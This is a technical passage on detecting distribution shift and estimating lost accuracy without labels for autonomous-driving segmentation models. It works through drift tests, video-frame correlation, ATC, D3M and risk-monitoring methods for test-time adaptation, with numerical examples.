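| Score | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU, source model | 68 | 45 | 62 | 60 | 58.75 |
| mIoU, adapted model | 72 | 48 | 66 | 65 | 62.75 |
| Person IoU, source model | 52 | 46 | 60 | 62 | 55.00 |
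| Person IoU, adapted model | 54 | 37 | 62 | 64 | 54.25 |

The mean mIoU rises by four points and the night mIoU by three, but IoU for people at night falls by nine. With 19 classes, that fall lowers the night mIoU by only 0.5 points and the overall mean by 0.1, so modest gains on road, sky and buildings easily hide it.

The team first has to check that the fall is real. If the change varies between night drives with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 3 to 15 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation. (It would be a better one if the team had searched all 76 combinations of class and condition for the worst result, so it should name the critical ones in advance.)

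The team next needs to know which kind of error has increased. Suppose the night images contain 10,000 person pixels, and each model wrongly marks another 1,000 pixels as person. The source model then finds 5,060 of the true pixels and the adapted model finds 4,070, so the share missed rises from 49% to 59%. The same fall in IoU could instead come from extra false detections, which would cause needless braking. People close to the camera also fill more pixels and so count for more in these figures, so the team should count how many whole pedestrians each model misses within stopping distance.

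If the team set a limit in step 1 of a two-point fall for people in any condition, the adapted model fails at night, and no gain elsewhere should offset that. The team could still release it for fog, rain and snow by day and keep the source model for night, but would then also have to test the switch between them, including at dusk and on foggy nights. However, the comparison shows only that the source model is better than the adapted one at night. If finding half the pixels of pedestrians isn't enough for the vehicle to drive safely, neither model should drive it after dark.

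## Detecting that the incoming images have changed

Without labels, a team cannot measure a deployed model's accuracy directly, but it can check whether the new images differ from those in the acceptance test. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes drift in inputs and predictions as a stand-in for accuracy when labels are missing.

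### Setting up a monitor

1. Choose what to measure on each image, such as its brightness and contrast, features from an encoder, or the model's outputs.
2. Collect a reference set of images from normal service.
3. Decide how many recent images to compare with the reference. These form the window.
4. Choose a test that turns the difference between the two sets into a number.
5. Set the level at which this number raises an alarm.

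Brightness and contrast take very little computation to measure, and an engineer can tell at once what a change in them means. Night lowers brightness and fog lowers contrast, but both measures can miss changes that features detect, such as reflections on a wet road.

The monitored model is often a poor source of features. If it adapts online, its features change whenever its weights change. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that adaptation can also remove the signs of weather that a monitor needs. A separate, frozen encoder avoids both problems.

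Images from the drives on which the model passed its acceptance test make a good reference, because when the monitor raises no alarm, conditions are similar to the tested ones. Training images are less suitable because, if they came from another camera, the monitor may raise an alarm on the first day and never stop.

### Comparing two sets of images

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one feature at a time. For each value z of that feature, it finds the share of reference images and the share of recent images below z. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 30% of reference images and 75% of recent ones have an edge strength below 4, and no other value gives a larger gap, the statistic is 0.45. With 100 independent images in each set, chance alone produces a gap above 0.19 about 5% of the time, so this feature has clearly changed.

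Testing 32 features gives 32 chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of features, which raises the required gap to about 0.27. For 768 features the required gap is 0.32, so sensitivity falls slowly as more features are tested.

Testing each feature separately misses changes in how features vary together. For example, two features that used to be high in the same images can become high in different ones while each keeps the same distribution.

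Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which some alignment methods minimise, can detect such a change because it compares whole feature vectors. Its usual estimate is

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y).

Here x and x′ are different reference images, and y and y′ are different recent ones. The kernel k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ) measures similarity, which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart. With σ = 1, reference values of 0 and 1 and recent values of 2 and 3, the similarity within each set is 0.37 and the average between the sets is 0.10. MMD² is then 0.37 + 0.37 − 0.20, or about 0.53. A permutation test checks whether a value is large by shuffling the images between the two sets many times and counting how often the shuffled value is at least as high.

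A third option is to train a domain classifier to tell reference images from recent ones, then test it on images held back from training. With 100 held-back images, 59 correct classifications would be enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses this kind of test with a nearest-neighbour classifier. An engineer can also rank the recent images by the classifier's confidence that they are recent, and use the ranking to choose which to inspect.

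Out-of-distribution scores are computed for each image separately. The simplest is the model's highest class probability, with a low value taken as a warning. Others measure how far an image's features lie from the reference. These scores can respond to a single frame, but they cannot detect a problem that appears only across frames. *Partial Wasserstein and Maximum Mean Discrepancy distances* (2021) gives the example of a frozen camera, which keeps sending the same normal-looking image.

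A monitor that runs once a minute with a 5% alarm level will raise about 72 false alarms a day even when nothing changes. Some tests control the error rate over repeated checks. The team can instead set the alarm threshold from the values it sees during normal operation, but if that period includes a foggy morning, the threshold may be too high to detect fog.

### What *Failing Loudly* found

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) compared these tests on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs. They added noise to images, rotated, shifted and enlarged them, altered them adversarially, or removed many images of one class. They varied the strength of the changes and the share of relevant images affected (10%, 50% or all). They ran each test on between 10 and 10,000 images at a 5% significance level, over five random splits of the data.

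The table gives the percentage of shifts detected. The autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, had random weights and no training.

| What the test compared | Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | KS | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Untrained autoencoder features | KS | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| Untrained autoencoder features | MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |
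| Class probabilities | KS | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Class probabilities | MMD | 16 | 35 | 50 | – |
| Most likely class only | Chi-squared | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Reference-or-recent classifier | Binomial | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

KS tests on the class probabilities did best overall, even though they did not account for how the probabilities varied together. The classifier detected changes poorly with 100 images or fewer, probably because it had only half of them from which to learn to tell old images from new. MMD was tested on at most 1,000 images because its computation grows with the square of the sample size.

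Small changes were hard to detect with any method. With 100 images, KS tests on class probabilities caught 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones. When a change affected 10% of the images, the tests caught it 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. A fleet monitor that pools images from a whole country could likewise miss fog in one valley, because the fog would affect only a small share of the images.

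### What later comparisons changed

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reproduced the published detection rates for the KS and MMD tests to within 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They then ran the tests on a shopping site's table of 137.5 million rows, with artificial changes added. The per-feature KS test raised an alarm on every window, changed or not, because some columns behaved like identifiers and the sampling method made the values in those columns differ between reference and window even without drift.

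An approximate MMD that scales to large datasets flagged 80.4% of changed windows and 3.2% of unchanged ones when the changes were strong, but it was unreliable when the changes affected fewer than 0.6% of rows. This doesn't show that MMD is better for images, but the KS failure could easily happen with a camera. One feature that responds to a clock printed in the corner of the frame would be enough to cause it, because the Bonferroni rule flags a change when any single feature looks different. Running the monitor on two sets of ordinary images before release should expose such a feature.

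Another result weakens the case for monitoring class probabilities. Gabetni and colleagues tested single-image scores for detecting covariate shift, and some methods based on class scores performed worst. They suggest that class probabilities discard the fine detail that reveals a change of appearance. The two studies do not directly conflict, because a window of images can reveal a small average change that is invisible in one image. Still, if a network has learned to ignore weather, its outputs reveal less about changes in the weather.

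### Slow drift and the choice of reference

Many monitors compare the latest window of images with the one just before it. With this moving reference, they detect sudden changes, such as entering a tunnel, but can completely miss gradual ones, such as dusk.

Suppose a feature's average moves by 0.05 standard deviations from each window to the next, and every window holds 100 independent images. The difference between two window averages has a standard error of √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.141 standard deviations. The average z-score between adjacent windows is then 0.05/0.141 ≈ 0.35, while a two-sided test at the 5% level requires a magnitude above 1.96. The test raises an alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing were changing. Waiting does not make the drift easier to detect, because each new window is compared with the one just before it, which has drifted too.

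Against a fixed reference, the changes add up. The sixth window after it differs by z = 2.1 on average, and the twentieth, a full standard deviation away, by z = 7.1. Enlarging the reference to 10,000 independent images would raise the sixth window's value to 3.0. (The running average in Hybrid-TTA's change detector has the same blind spot as a moving reference.)

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that small windows suit sudden changes but may miss gradual ones, while large windows can miss rapid changes. According to *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024), comparing two adjacent sliding windows cannot detect a cycle whose period equals the window length. For example, if each window covers 24 hours, both contain one whole night, so a regular cycle of day and night produces no difference between them. This is useful if the team has already tested the model at night,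 but the comparison would also miss fog that forms every morning. A fixed reference collected in a month without fog would reveal it.

A fixed reference collected in June will trigger alarms all winter. The team can instead keep several references and compare images from a January evening with those from earlier January evenings when the model did well. It makes sense to also run a moving reference to detect sudden changes.

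### Why 30 frames are not 30 samples

Suppose a feature has a correlation of ρ = 0.99 between consecutive video frames, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further frame. Then n frames estimate the feature's average about as precisely as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent frames would. A minute of video at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 frames, which is equivalent to about nine independent ones.

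A test that treats all 1,800 frames as independent underestimates the standard error by a factor of about 14, so ordinary differences in traffic look like drift. In this example, comparing two separate minutes of video from unchanged conditions would raise a false alarm about 89% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues left open the question of correlated streams, and their detection rates do not apply to raw video.

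The easiest remedy is to use fewer frames. In this example, frames ten seconds apart have a correlation of about 0.05, so six frames a minute carry much of the information that the full 1,800 do. The right spacing depends on the camera's speed and surroundings, and the team can find it by measuring the feature's correlation with its own past values. The Ljung–Box test checks whether correlation remains, although it did not reliably detect every kind of dependence in the simulations in *Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors* (2023).

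Even well-spaced frames from one drive share a route and sky conditions, so a permutation test should shuffle whole drives instead of frames. The test needs enough drives to be able to produce a small p-value. With three drives in each set, there are only 20 possible splits, and swapping the two sets leaves MMD unchanged, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.10. With five in each set, there are 252 splits and the minimum is about 0.008.

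Several vehicles can supply independent images faster than one. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (2023) explains that a collection of independent streams can be reduced to the ordinary case of independent data. This would not apply to vehicles driving in convoy, because their streams would not be independent of each other.

### Recognising bad weather

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) used large pretrained encoders to extract features from the perception system's training images, then modelled the distribution of those features. An image gets a low score if it falls in a sparsely populated part of that distribution. They report that this outperformed existing out-of-distribution methods, and that discarding low-scoring images improved the average segmentation result on the rest.

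The score of theirs that takes the least compute is the cosine similarity between an image's features and the average training features. If the average is (4, 3), an image with features (3, 4) scores 24/25 = 0.96, and one with (0, 5) scores 0.60. But an image with (2, 1.5) scores 1, the maximum, because cosine similarity ignores length. Fog that weakened every feature by the same factor would not change the score, so the team should also monitor the length.

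Gabetni and colleagues tested weather detection on ACDC, treating the clear images as normal and the bad-weather images as shifted. They reached an AUROC of 82.83% using features from a middle layer of DINOv2. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted image gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

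This result depended on the method, S-PUNA, as well as the features. S-PUNA starts with known normal images and an unlabelled pool of normal and shifted images. It marks the pool images closest to the normal set as normal and the farthest as shifted, extends both groups through their nearest neighbours, and trains a small classifier on the two groups. A team would therefore need some bad-weather images before the monitor could work, but would not have to sort them. In the ImageNet experiments, average AUROC was 98.2% when half the pool was shifted and 91.6% when only 5% was.

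An AUROC of 83% is modest for a dataset that contains only intense bad weather. If the scores for clear and bad-weather images follow normal distributions of equal width, their means are 1.34 standard deviations apart. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clear images would detect only about 38% of bad-weather images, and at 30 frames per second it would produce an average of three false alarms every two seconds in clear weather. Averaging the scores of 16 independent images reduces the standard deviation to a quarter of that for single images. At the same false-alarm rate, the monitor would detect nearly every 16-image window of bad weather.

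The best layer for detecting a change may not be the best for measuring its severity. On ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions, the middle-layer distance from normal images rose only from 0.071 to 0.074 between the mildest and harshest levels, while the last-layer distance rose from 0.215 to 0.383. A monitor for thickening fog might need both layers.

### How long detection takes

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared detectors that a drone might carry. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and used other collections as the shifted data, so the changes involved places and cameras more than weather. Tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 images generally detected the shift more often as the window grew. The Cramér–von Mises test, which is similar to KS but adds up the gaps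 between two distributions instead of taking the largest, did well even with 16 images. However, the reported detection rate counts only shifted windows, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

Six single-image scores had AUROCs of 71% to 77% on one of these shifts. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one kind of image correctly, they misclassified 83% to 88% of the other kind. They took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, generally less than the window tests.

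These times measure computation, not detection delay. For window tests, Almansour and Tonguz started timing once the window was full, because the time to fill it depends on the application. On the road, filling the window can easily take longer than the computation. At one frame every ten seconds, a window of 64 frames takes almost 11 minutes to fill, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 9 km. A window of 16 takes 2 minutes 40 seconds, or about 2.2 km. Slow drift adds further delay because the early windows differ too little from the reference to raise an alarm.

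A running total can detect a change sooner because it updates with every new frame. *Score-Based Quickest Change Detection and Fault Identification for Multi-Stream Signals* (2025) tested one on frames from real street video, arranged into artificial streams that switched from ordinary daytime to events such as a busy pub night. The total tended to fall before the switch and rise after it, so an alarm could sound as soon as the total crossed a set level. A gradual change such as dusk would be harder to detect than these sudden switches.

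Even a good window test will often be too slow to protect a car in the first few seconds after it enters a fog bank. Simple contrast measurements or a fog sensor are better suited to this. Window tests are more useful for noticing that images from a route, season or camera no longer resemble the reference images.

### Change without harm

A monitor can correctly detect a change that does not harm the model's performance. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, define drift as any statistical dependence between the data and the time of observation. By that definition, images from nearly every outdoor camera drift every day, even when the model processing them still performs well.

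Rabanser and colleagues found two harmless shifts in standard datasets. In COIL-100, a set of objects photographed from all sides, they used half of the viewing angles as the reference and the other half as the new data. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier remained just as accurate. The tests also detected a shift between MNIST's training and test images, partly because the sixes in the two sets had slightly different shapes. They checked labelled examples and judged that shift harmless too. With enough images, a test can detect differences too small to affect a model.

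The reverse can also happen, as with black ice, because no test on the images can detect a change that they do not contain.

How much accuracy a shift removes also depends on the model. When Almansour and Tonguz moved their classifiers to one of the new aerial collections, a small convolutional network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%, while a transformer's fell from 98.8% to 91.5%. A monitor built on a separate encoder would have given the same reading for both, although the convolutional network lost nearly twice as much accuracy. To decide whether a shift is harmful, the team needs an estimate of the model's own error.

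## Estimating lost accuracy without labels

A drift monitor can detect that tonight's images differ from the reference images, but not how many more pedestrians the model is missing. Several methods estimate the drop in accuracy from the model's outputs. They all require an assumption about the shift, because the same unlabelled images can be consistent with very different error rates.

### One set of images, two error rates

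Suppose half the upright shapes in a labelled noon set are people and half are poles, and that 90% of the people and 30% of the poles look dark. A simple model classifies every dark shape as a person and every light one as a pole, so it is wrong on 10% of people and 30% of poles, or 20% overall. In a new unlabelled set, 78% of the shapes are dark, up from 60% in the noon set.

The same unlabelled images could come from either label shift or covariate shift. Under label shift, people and poles look as they did before and only their proportions have changed. People must then make up 80% of the shapes, and the model's error has fallen to 14%. Under covariate shift, dark and light shapes are each as likely to be people as they were at noon. A quarter of the dark shapes are still poles and an eighth of the light ones are still people, so the error has risen to about 22%.

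Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new images without assumptions that establish how the correct labels depend on those images. This holds even with perfect knowledge of the labelled source data and the new images. Assuming covariate shift is enough only if every kind of new image also occurs in the source data. Images of dense fog don't meet this condition for a model trained on clear days.

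Garg and colleagues compared five estimators, each of which replaces the missing labels with a different assumption.

| Estimator | Estimated accuracy on the new images | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Mean of the highest class probability | The model is calibrated on the new images |
| Difference of confidences | Source accuracy minus the fall in mean confidence | Accuracy falls by as much as confidence |
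| Reweighted source errors | Source accuracy, reweighted to match the new mix of confidence levels | Predictions with the same confidence are right equally often in both sets |
| Agreement of two models | Share of images on which two separately trained copies agree | The copies disagree about as often as one of them is wrong |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | Share of images above a confidence threshold | Wrong answers above the threshold balance right answers below it |

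### Average thresholded confidence

ATC takes a few lines of code. Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 labelled source validation images wrong. The team sorts them by confidence and sets the threshold so that 100 fall below it, say at 0.70. It then runs the model on 1,000 new images. If 250 fall below 0.70, the estimated error is 25% and the estimated accuracy is 75%.

The images below the threshold don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong. The true number of errors is

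images below the threshold − right answers below it + wrong answers above it.

The team chose the threshold so that the last two terms cancel on the validation images. The estimate is correct on the new images if the terms also cancel there.

In fog, ATC can overestimate accuracy. Suppose 250 of 1,000 foggy images fall below the confidence threshold, so ATC estimates 75% accuracy. If the model gets 60 of those right but gets 160 of the other 750 wrong, for instance by labelling a grey wall as sky with 95% confidence, it makes 250 − 60 + 160 = 350 errors, and its true accuracy is 65%. The overestimate comes from confident mistakes that are more common in the new conditions. Overconfidence that affects the source and new images alike does less harm, because the threshold moves with it.

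Entropy minimisation, the objective used by Tent, can make the estimate wrong without changing any of the model's answers. Suppose adaptation doubles the difference between a two-class model's scores on every image. The leading class stays the same, but a confidence of 0.604 rises to 0.70, so only images that started below 0.604 remain under the old threshold of 0.70. If those are 8% of the new images, estimated accuracy rises from 75% to 92%, although actual accuracy has not changed. Running the adapted model on the labelled validation images again would move the threshold to about 0.84 and restore the estimate of 75%. This works here because adaptation increased the score differences equally in both sets.

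The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for DenseNet-121 networks that classify photographs. Garg and colleagues first calibrated each network on source data with temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by one fitted number. In the ATC column, the confidence score is the highest class probability.

| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Reweighted errors | Two models | ATC |
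|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Satellite images, later years and other regions | 12.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

An error of three or four points would be good enough for many decisions about a deployed model, but the error can be much larger. The last row for Living-17, a set built from ImageNet's class hierarchy, gives results on subtypes that were missing from training, as if a street model had learned "vehicle" from cars and vans and then had to classify snowploughs. ATC was off by 14.5 points there, and the other methods by more than 23.

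Labels from another shift help less than one might hope. Garg and colleagues used labelled images of familiar subtypes to fit a correction to the difference of confidences. In one test on new subtypes, the correction reduced that method's average error from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC had an average error of 10.2 without any correction.

ATC is exact in a simple constructed problem where the classifier relies partly on a misleading cue and the shift changes only how often the cue agrees with the true label. The classifier makes all its mistakes on images where the cue misleads it. When such images become more common, errors and low-confidence answers increase in the same proportion. By analogy, ATC should do well on a drive that contains more of the kinds of difficult images already in the validation set. There is much less reason to expect this when fog produces a kind of difficult image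 that the set doesn't contain.

For segmentation, a team could apply the same calculation to pixels, but this would estimate pixel accuracy, which depends mostly on road and sky. Setting a separate threshold for pixels labelled "person" would estimate how many of those labels are right, but it would not reveal a pedestrian whom the model confidently labelled as road.

### Disagreement between plausible models

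Many classifiers can fit the source data equally well. If they also give the same answers on the new images, those answers probably don't depend on an arbitrary choice made in training. If they start to disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor called D3M based on this idea. D3M raises an alarm when disagreement is unusually high, but it does not estimate accuracy.

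1. **Train.** The network's last layer outputs a probability distribution over class scores instead of one fixed set. The average over this distribution gives the model's normal prediction.
2. **Calibrate.** Draw a batch of m held-out source images. Sample K alternative sets of labels from the last layer, and count how often each set disagrees with the normal predictions. Record the highest of the K disagreement rates. Repeat for many batches.
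3. **Deploy.** Calculate the same maximum for m new images, and raise an alarm if it is at or above the 1 − α quantile of the recorded values.

Suppose batches contain 50 images, α = 0.10, and the maximum disagreement reaches 18% in only one calibration batch in ten. A foggy batch would then raise an alarm if one set of sampled labels disagreed on 13 images, or 26%. Calibration is the last step that needs source images, so a vehicle wouldn't have to store them.

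D3M can ignore a harmless shift that an input test would detect, because a change such as a brighter road surface can alter every image without altering the disagreement rate. But D3M is still vulnerable to overconfidence. Sampling only the last layer gave too little variety, so Nguyen and colleagues also draw each label at random from the class probabilities. If every sampled set of probabilities for an image is close to 100% for the same wrong class, the labels drawn from them will therefore almost never disagree.

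The guarantees apply to an idealised version for two classes, which searches every classifier whose source error is below a limit. If no such classifier disagrees with the model more often on the new images than on the source images, the false-alarm rate is at most

α + (1 − α) × a term of order exp(−nε₀² + d).

Here n is the number of labelled training images, ε₀ is a safety margin on the error, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. With a margin of 0.05, the extra term is small only if n is well above 400 times d. That is possible for a simple classifier but unrealistic for a large network.

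Detection also requires that the highest disagreement rate any accurate classifier can reach be greater on the new images than on the source images. Otherwise, the chance of an alarm stays on the order of α, however many images arrive. A more accurate source model makes this failure less likely.

The link between disagreement and real error is weaker than the paper's equivalence result suggests. If the labelling rule stays the same and the model's error rises, some accurate classifier must disagree with the model more often, because the true labelling rule is itself such a classifier. To prove the converse, that a rise in disagreement implies a rise in error, the paper requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the two sets of images and ε is the source error. Total variation is the largest difference in probability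 that the two distributions give to any event. Disagreement is one such event, so its rate can rise by at most κ, which is always less than 2(κ + ε) after a real shift. The condition therefore never holds, and the evidence that an alarm indicates lost accuracy has to come from the experiments.

Those experiments used α = 0.10. The table gives the percentage of harmful shifts that each method detected. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, and Camelyon17 contains stained tissue slides from different hospitals. Detectron (2023) also uses disagreement, but it needs the training data and retrains models for each test.

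| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 20 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | Camelyon17, 20 images | Camelyon17, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with a learned kernel | 10 | 5 | 62 | 69 |
| Deep ensemble | 52 | 68 | 26 | 82 |
| Detectron | 54 | 83 | 100 | 96 |
| D3M | 45 | 74 | 93 | 99 |

D3M detected shifts roughly as well as Detectron while using much less computation. Its results varied more, especially on a small set of heart-disease records. There, with 50 patients, it detected 69% of shifts, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs.

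Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records to test D3M on a harmless shift. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then ran it on later half-year periods. The model's performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell and D3M detected the change. Neither test involved weather. The tissue slides are the closest to a change in weather, because differences in staining and imaging change how the same kind of tissue looks.

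### Comparing the source and adapted models

Running the frozen source model beside the adapted one, suggested earlier as a safeguard against hostile images, may also reveal harmful updates. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from real bad weather in *Should This Case Be Adapted?*. They adapted a SegFormer network to each ACDC image separately, restoring the source weights after each one. They then grouped the pixels whose predicted labels had changed into connected regions, and used the true labels to measure what share of the changed area lay in regions that adaptation had made worse.

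With Tent at a low learning rate, the number of changed regions had a rank correlation of 0.50 with this harmful share over 406 images. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated.) Many scattered changes were therefore a moderately good sign of harm. A team would need this sign most when adaptation is aggressive, but it failed with a learning rate 20 times higher and eight steps instead of four, where the correlation was −0.15 over 306 images.

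The comparison also can't be expected to predict the overall score. On heart scans, the mean change from adaptation was almost exactly zero, although adaptation worsened the results on 58.7% of the scans. None of the signals Wang and colleagues tested reliably identified the cases whose overall score fell.

### Checking all day

Repeated testing causes false alarms here, as it does for drift monitors. Testing once a minute at the 5% level means 480 tests in an eight-hour day, with 24 expected false alarms.

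A confidence sequence solves this by giving a lower bound on the error rate that holds at every check simultaneously. A 95% confidence sequence has a 5% chance of ever being too high, however long the monitor runs, whereas an ordinary 95% lower bound has that chance at each check.

A simple method divides the 5% among the checks in shrinking portions, with 3.0% for the first, 0.8% for the second and 0.3% for the third. Each portion is inversely proportional to the square of the check number, so the total never exceeds 5%, however many checks the team runs. Dividing the 5% this way widens the margin. Suppose the team labels one independent image a minute and uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages. After 480 images, the lower bound is 12.8 points below the measured error, whereas it would be 5.6 points below if the team had planned a single check at the end of the day.

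Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) turned this into a test for harmful shift in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. Risk here means the model's expected loss, such as its error rate. The team chooses a tolerance, and the test raises an alarm when

lower bound on the running risk > upper bound on the source risk + tolerance.

The running risk is the average risk since monitoring began. If it has never exceeded the source risk by more than the tolerance, a false alarm can occur only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. Allowing the source bound a 2.5% chance of failure and the confidence sequence a 17.5% chance therefore limits the chance of any false alarm to 20%.

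For example, if the model is wrong on 10% of 1,000 labelled source images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the upper bound at 14.3%. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm level is 19.3%. Using 10,000 source images would lower the alarm level to about 16.4%, so a larger calibration set makes the monitor more sensitive.

The method needs no assumption about how the data shift, but it requires independent observations, and consecutive video frames are not independent. It is also slow to detect a rise in error after a long period of low error. Suppose a model has a 10% error for seven hours and then enters fog, where its error is 40%. The running average error takes another 84 minutes to pass 15%, and the confidence margin adds further delay. Restarting the monitor for each drive would shorten the delay, but each restart has its own chance of a false alarm.

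Conformal martingales also allow continuous checking, but they test for any change in the data. Each new image gets a score for how unusual it is, and its rank among the earlier scores becomes a p-value. If the images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. One fair bet multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 if p is evenly spread. If the images are exchangeable, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

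If fog made every p-value 0.1, each image would multiply the money by 1.4, and the alarm would sound after nine images. But after 100 ordinary images, the money would typically have shrunk to about 0.01, and the same fog would take 23 images to detect. More elaborate betting schemes limit this loss. Like the drift tests described earlier, a conformal martingale can respond to harmless changes, but this is less likely if the bets are based on something closely tied to error.

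### Monitoring a model that adapts

The test that Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed needs true labels and assumes a fixed model. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, removed both requirements. Their monitor flags a prediction as doubtful when 1 minus its highest class probability exceeds a threshold. For classification error, the core of their bound is

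running error ≥ average share of new images flagged − share of source images flagged although correct.

If the monitor flags 30% of the new images, and 5% of the source images were correct but flagged, the error is at least 25%. (The full method lowers this figure to allow for limited data.)

This bound follows from the same counting as ATC but needs a weaker assumption, which is that false flags on the new images don't exceed those on the source images by more than the real mistakes the monitor misses. Confident mistakes therefore don't cause false alarms, but they do make the bound too low, so the monitor may not raise an alarm when the model fails.

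Tent makes every prediction more confident, which makes the monitor less likely to raise an alarm. Schirmer and colleagues therefore choose a new threshold after each update by running the updated model on 1,000 stored, labelled source images. A vehicle that processes 30 images a second would need about 33 seconds to run them all, so it could not reset the threshold after every frame.

They set the tolerance at five percentage points and the false-alarm limit at 20%, then monitored Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT. With the strongest noise added to ImageNet photographs, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for all four methods. It raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet images, or on satellite images where the error rose over the years but remained within the tolerance. In a separate test, they gave Tent a very high learning rate to make it collapse. The model soon assigned every image to one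 class, and the monitor detected the collapse shortly afterwards.

For methods that adapt only the last layer, confidence varied too little between images to be a reliable warning signal, so the monitor missed severe shifts. Distance from the nearest class's typical features gave a better bound. A team needs true labels from the new conditions to confirm that it has picked the right signal.

### Adding a few true labels

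Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid that assumption by combining a few true labels with many synthetic ones. Another model, usually a larger one, supplies the synthetic labels. The true labels then correct its mistakes:

estimated error = η × (error against synthetic labels, unlabelled images) + (error against true labels, audited images) − η × (error against synthetic labels, audited images).

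The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the synthetic labels. Suppose η = 1 and the vehicle's model disagrees with the larger one on 18% of 1,500 unlabelled images. On 100 audited images, it disagrees with the larger model on 20 and is wrong on 24. The estimated error rate is 18% + (24% − 20%) = 22%.

The two synthetic terms cancel on average whatever labels the larger model gives, so its mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. If 18 of the audited images in this example count as errors under both kinds of label, the standard error is about 3.0 points, compared with 4.3 from the 100 true labels alone. Matching that precision with only true labels would take about 207 of them. If the larger model were poor, η = 1 could give a worse estimate than the true labels alone, so Zhang and colleagues set η from recent data. η must not depend on the current batch, because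 that could bias the estimate.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs, which are only 32 pixels wide, with noise that slowly increased. Each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled images. The true error passed the limit at step 600. The table compares their results with those of Schirmer and colleagues, whose noise was stronger and started immediately.

| Test | Model | Labels at each step | False-alarm limit | Alarm |
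|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise, ImageNet | Adapting | None | 20% | Within 25 steps |
| Slowly growing noise, CIFAR-10 | Fixed | None | 25% | None during the test |
| Slowly growing noise, CIFAR-10 | Fixed | 1 true | 25% | About 200 steps after the limit |
| Slowly growing noise, CIFAR-10 | Fixed | 1 true, 15 synthetic | 25% | About 160 steps after the limit |

The third and fourth rows show that synthetic labels reduced the delay by about a fifth. The unlabelled monitor in the second row uses the method of Schirmer and colleagues, which suggests that the method's fast alarms depended on a large, sudden change. Even the best monitor for slow change took 160 steps, or 2 hours 40 minutes at one step a minute.

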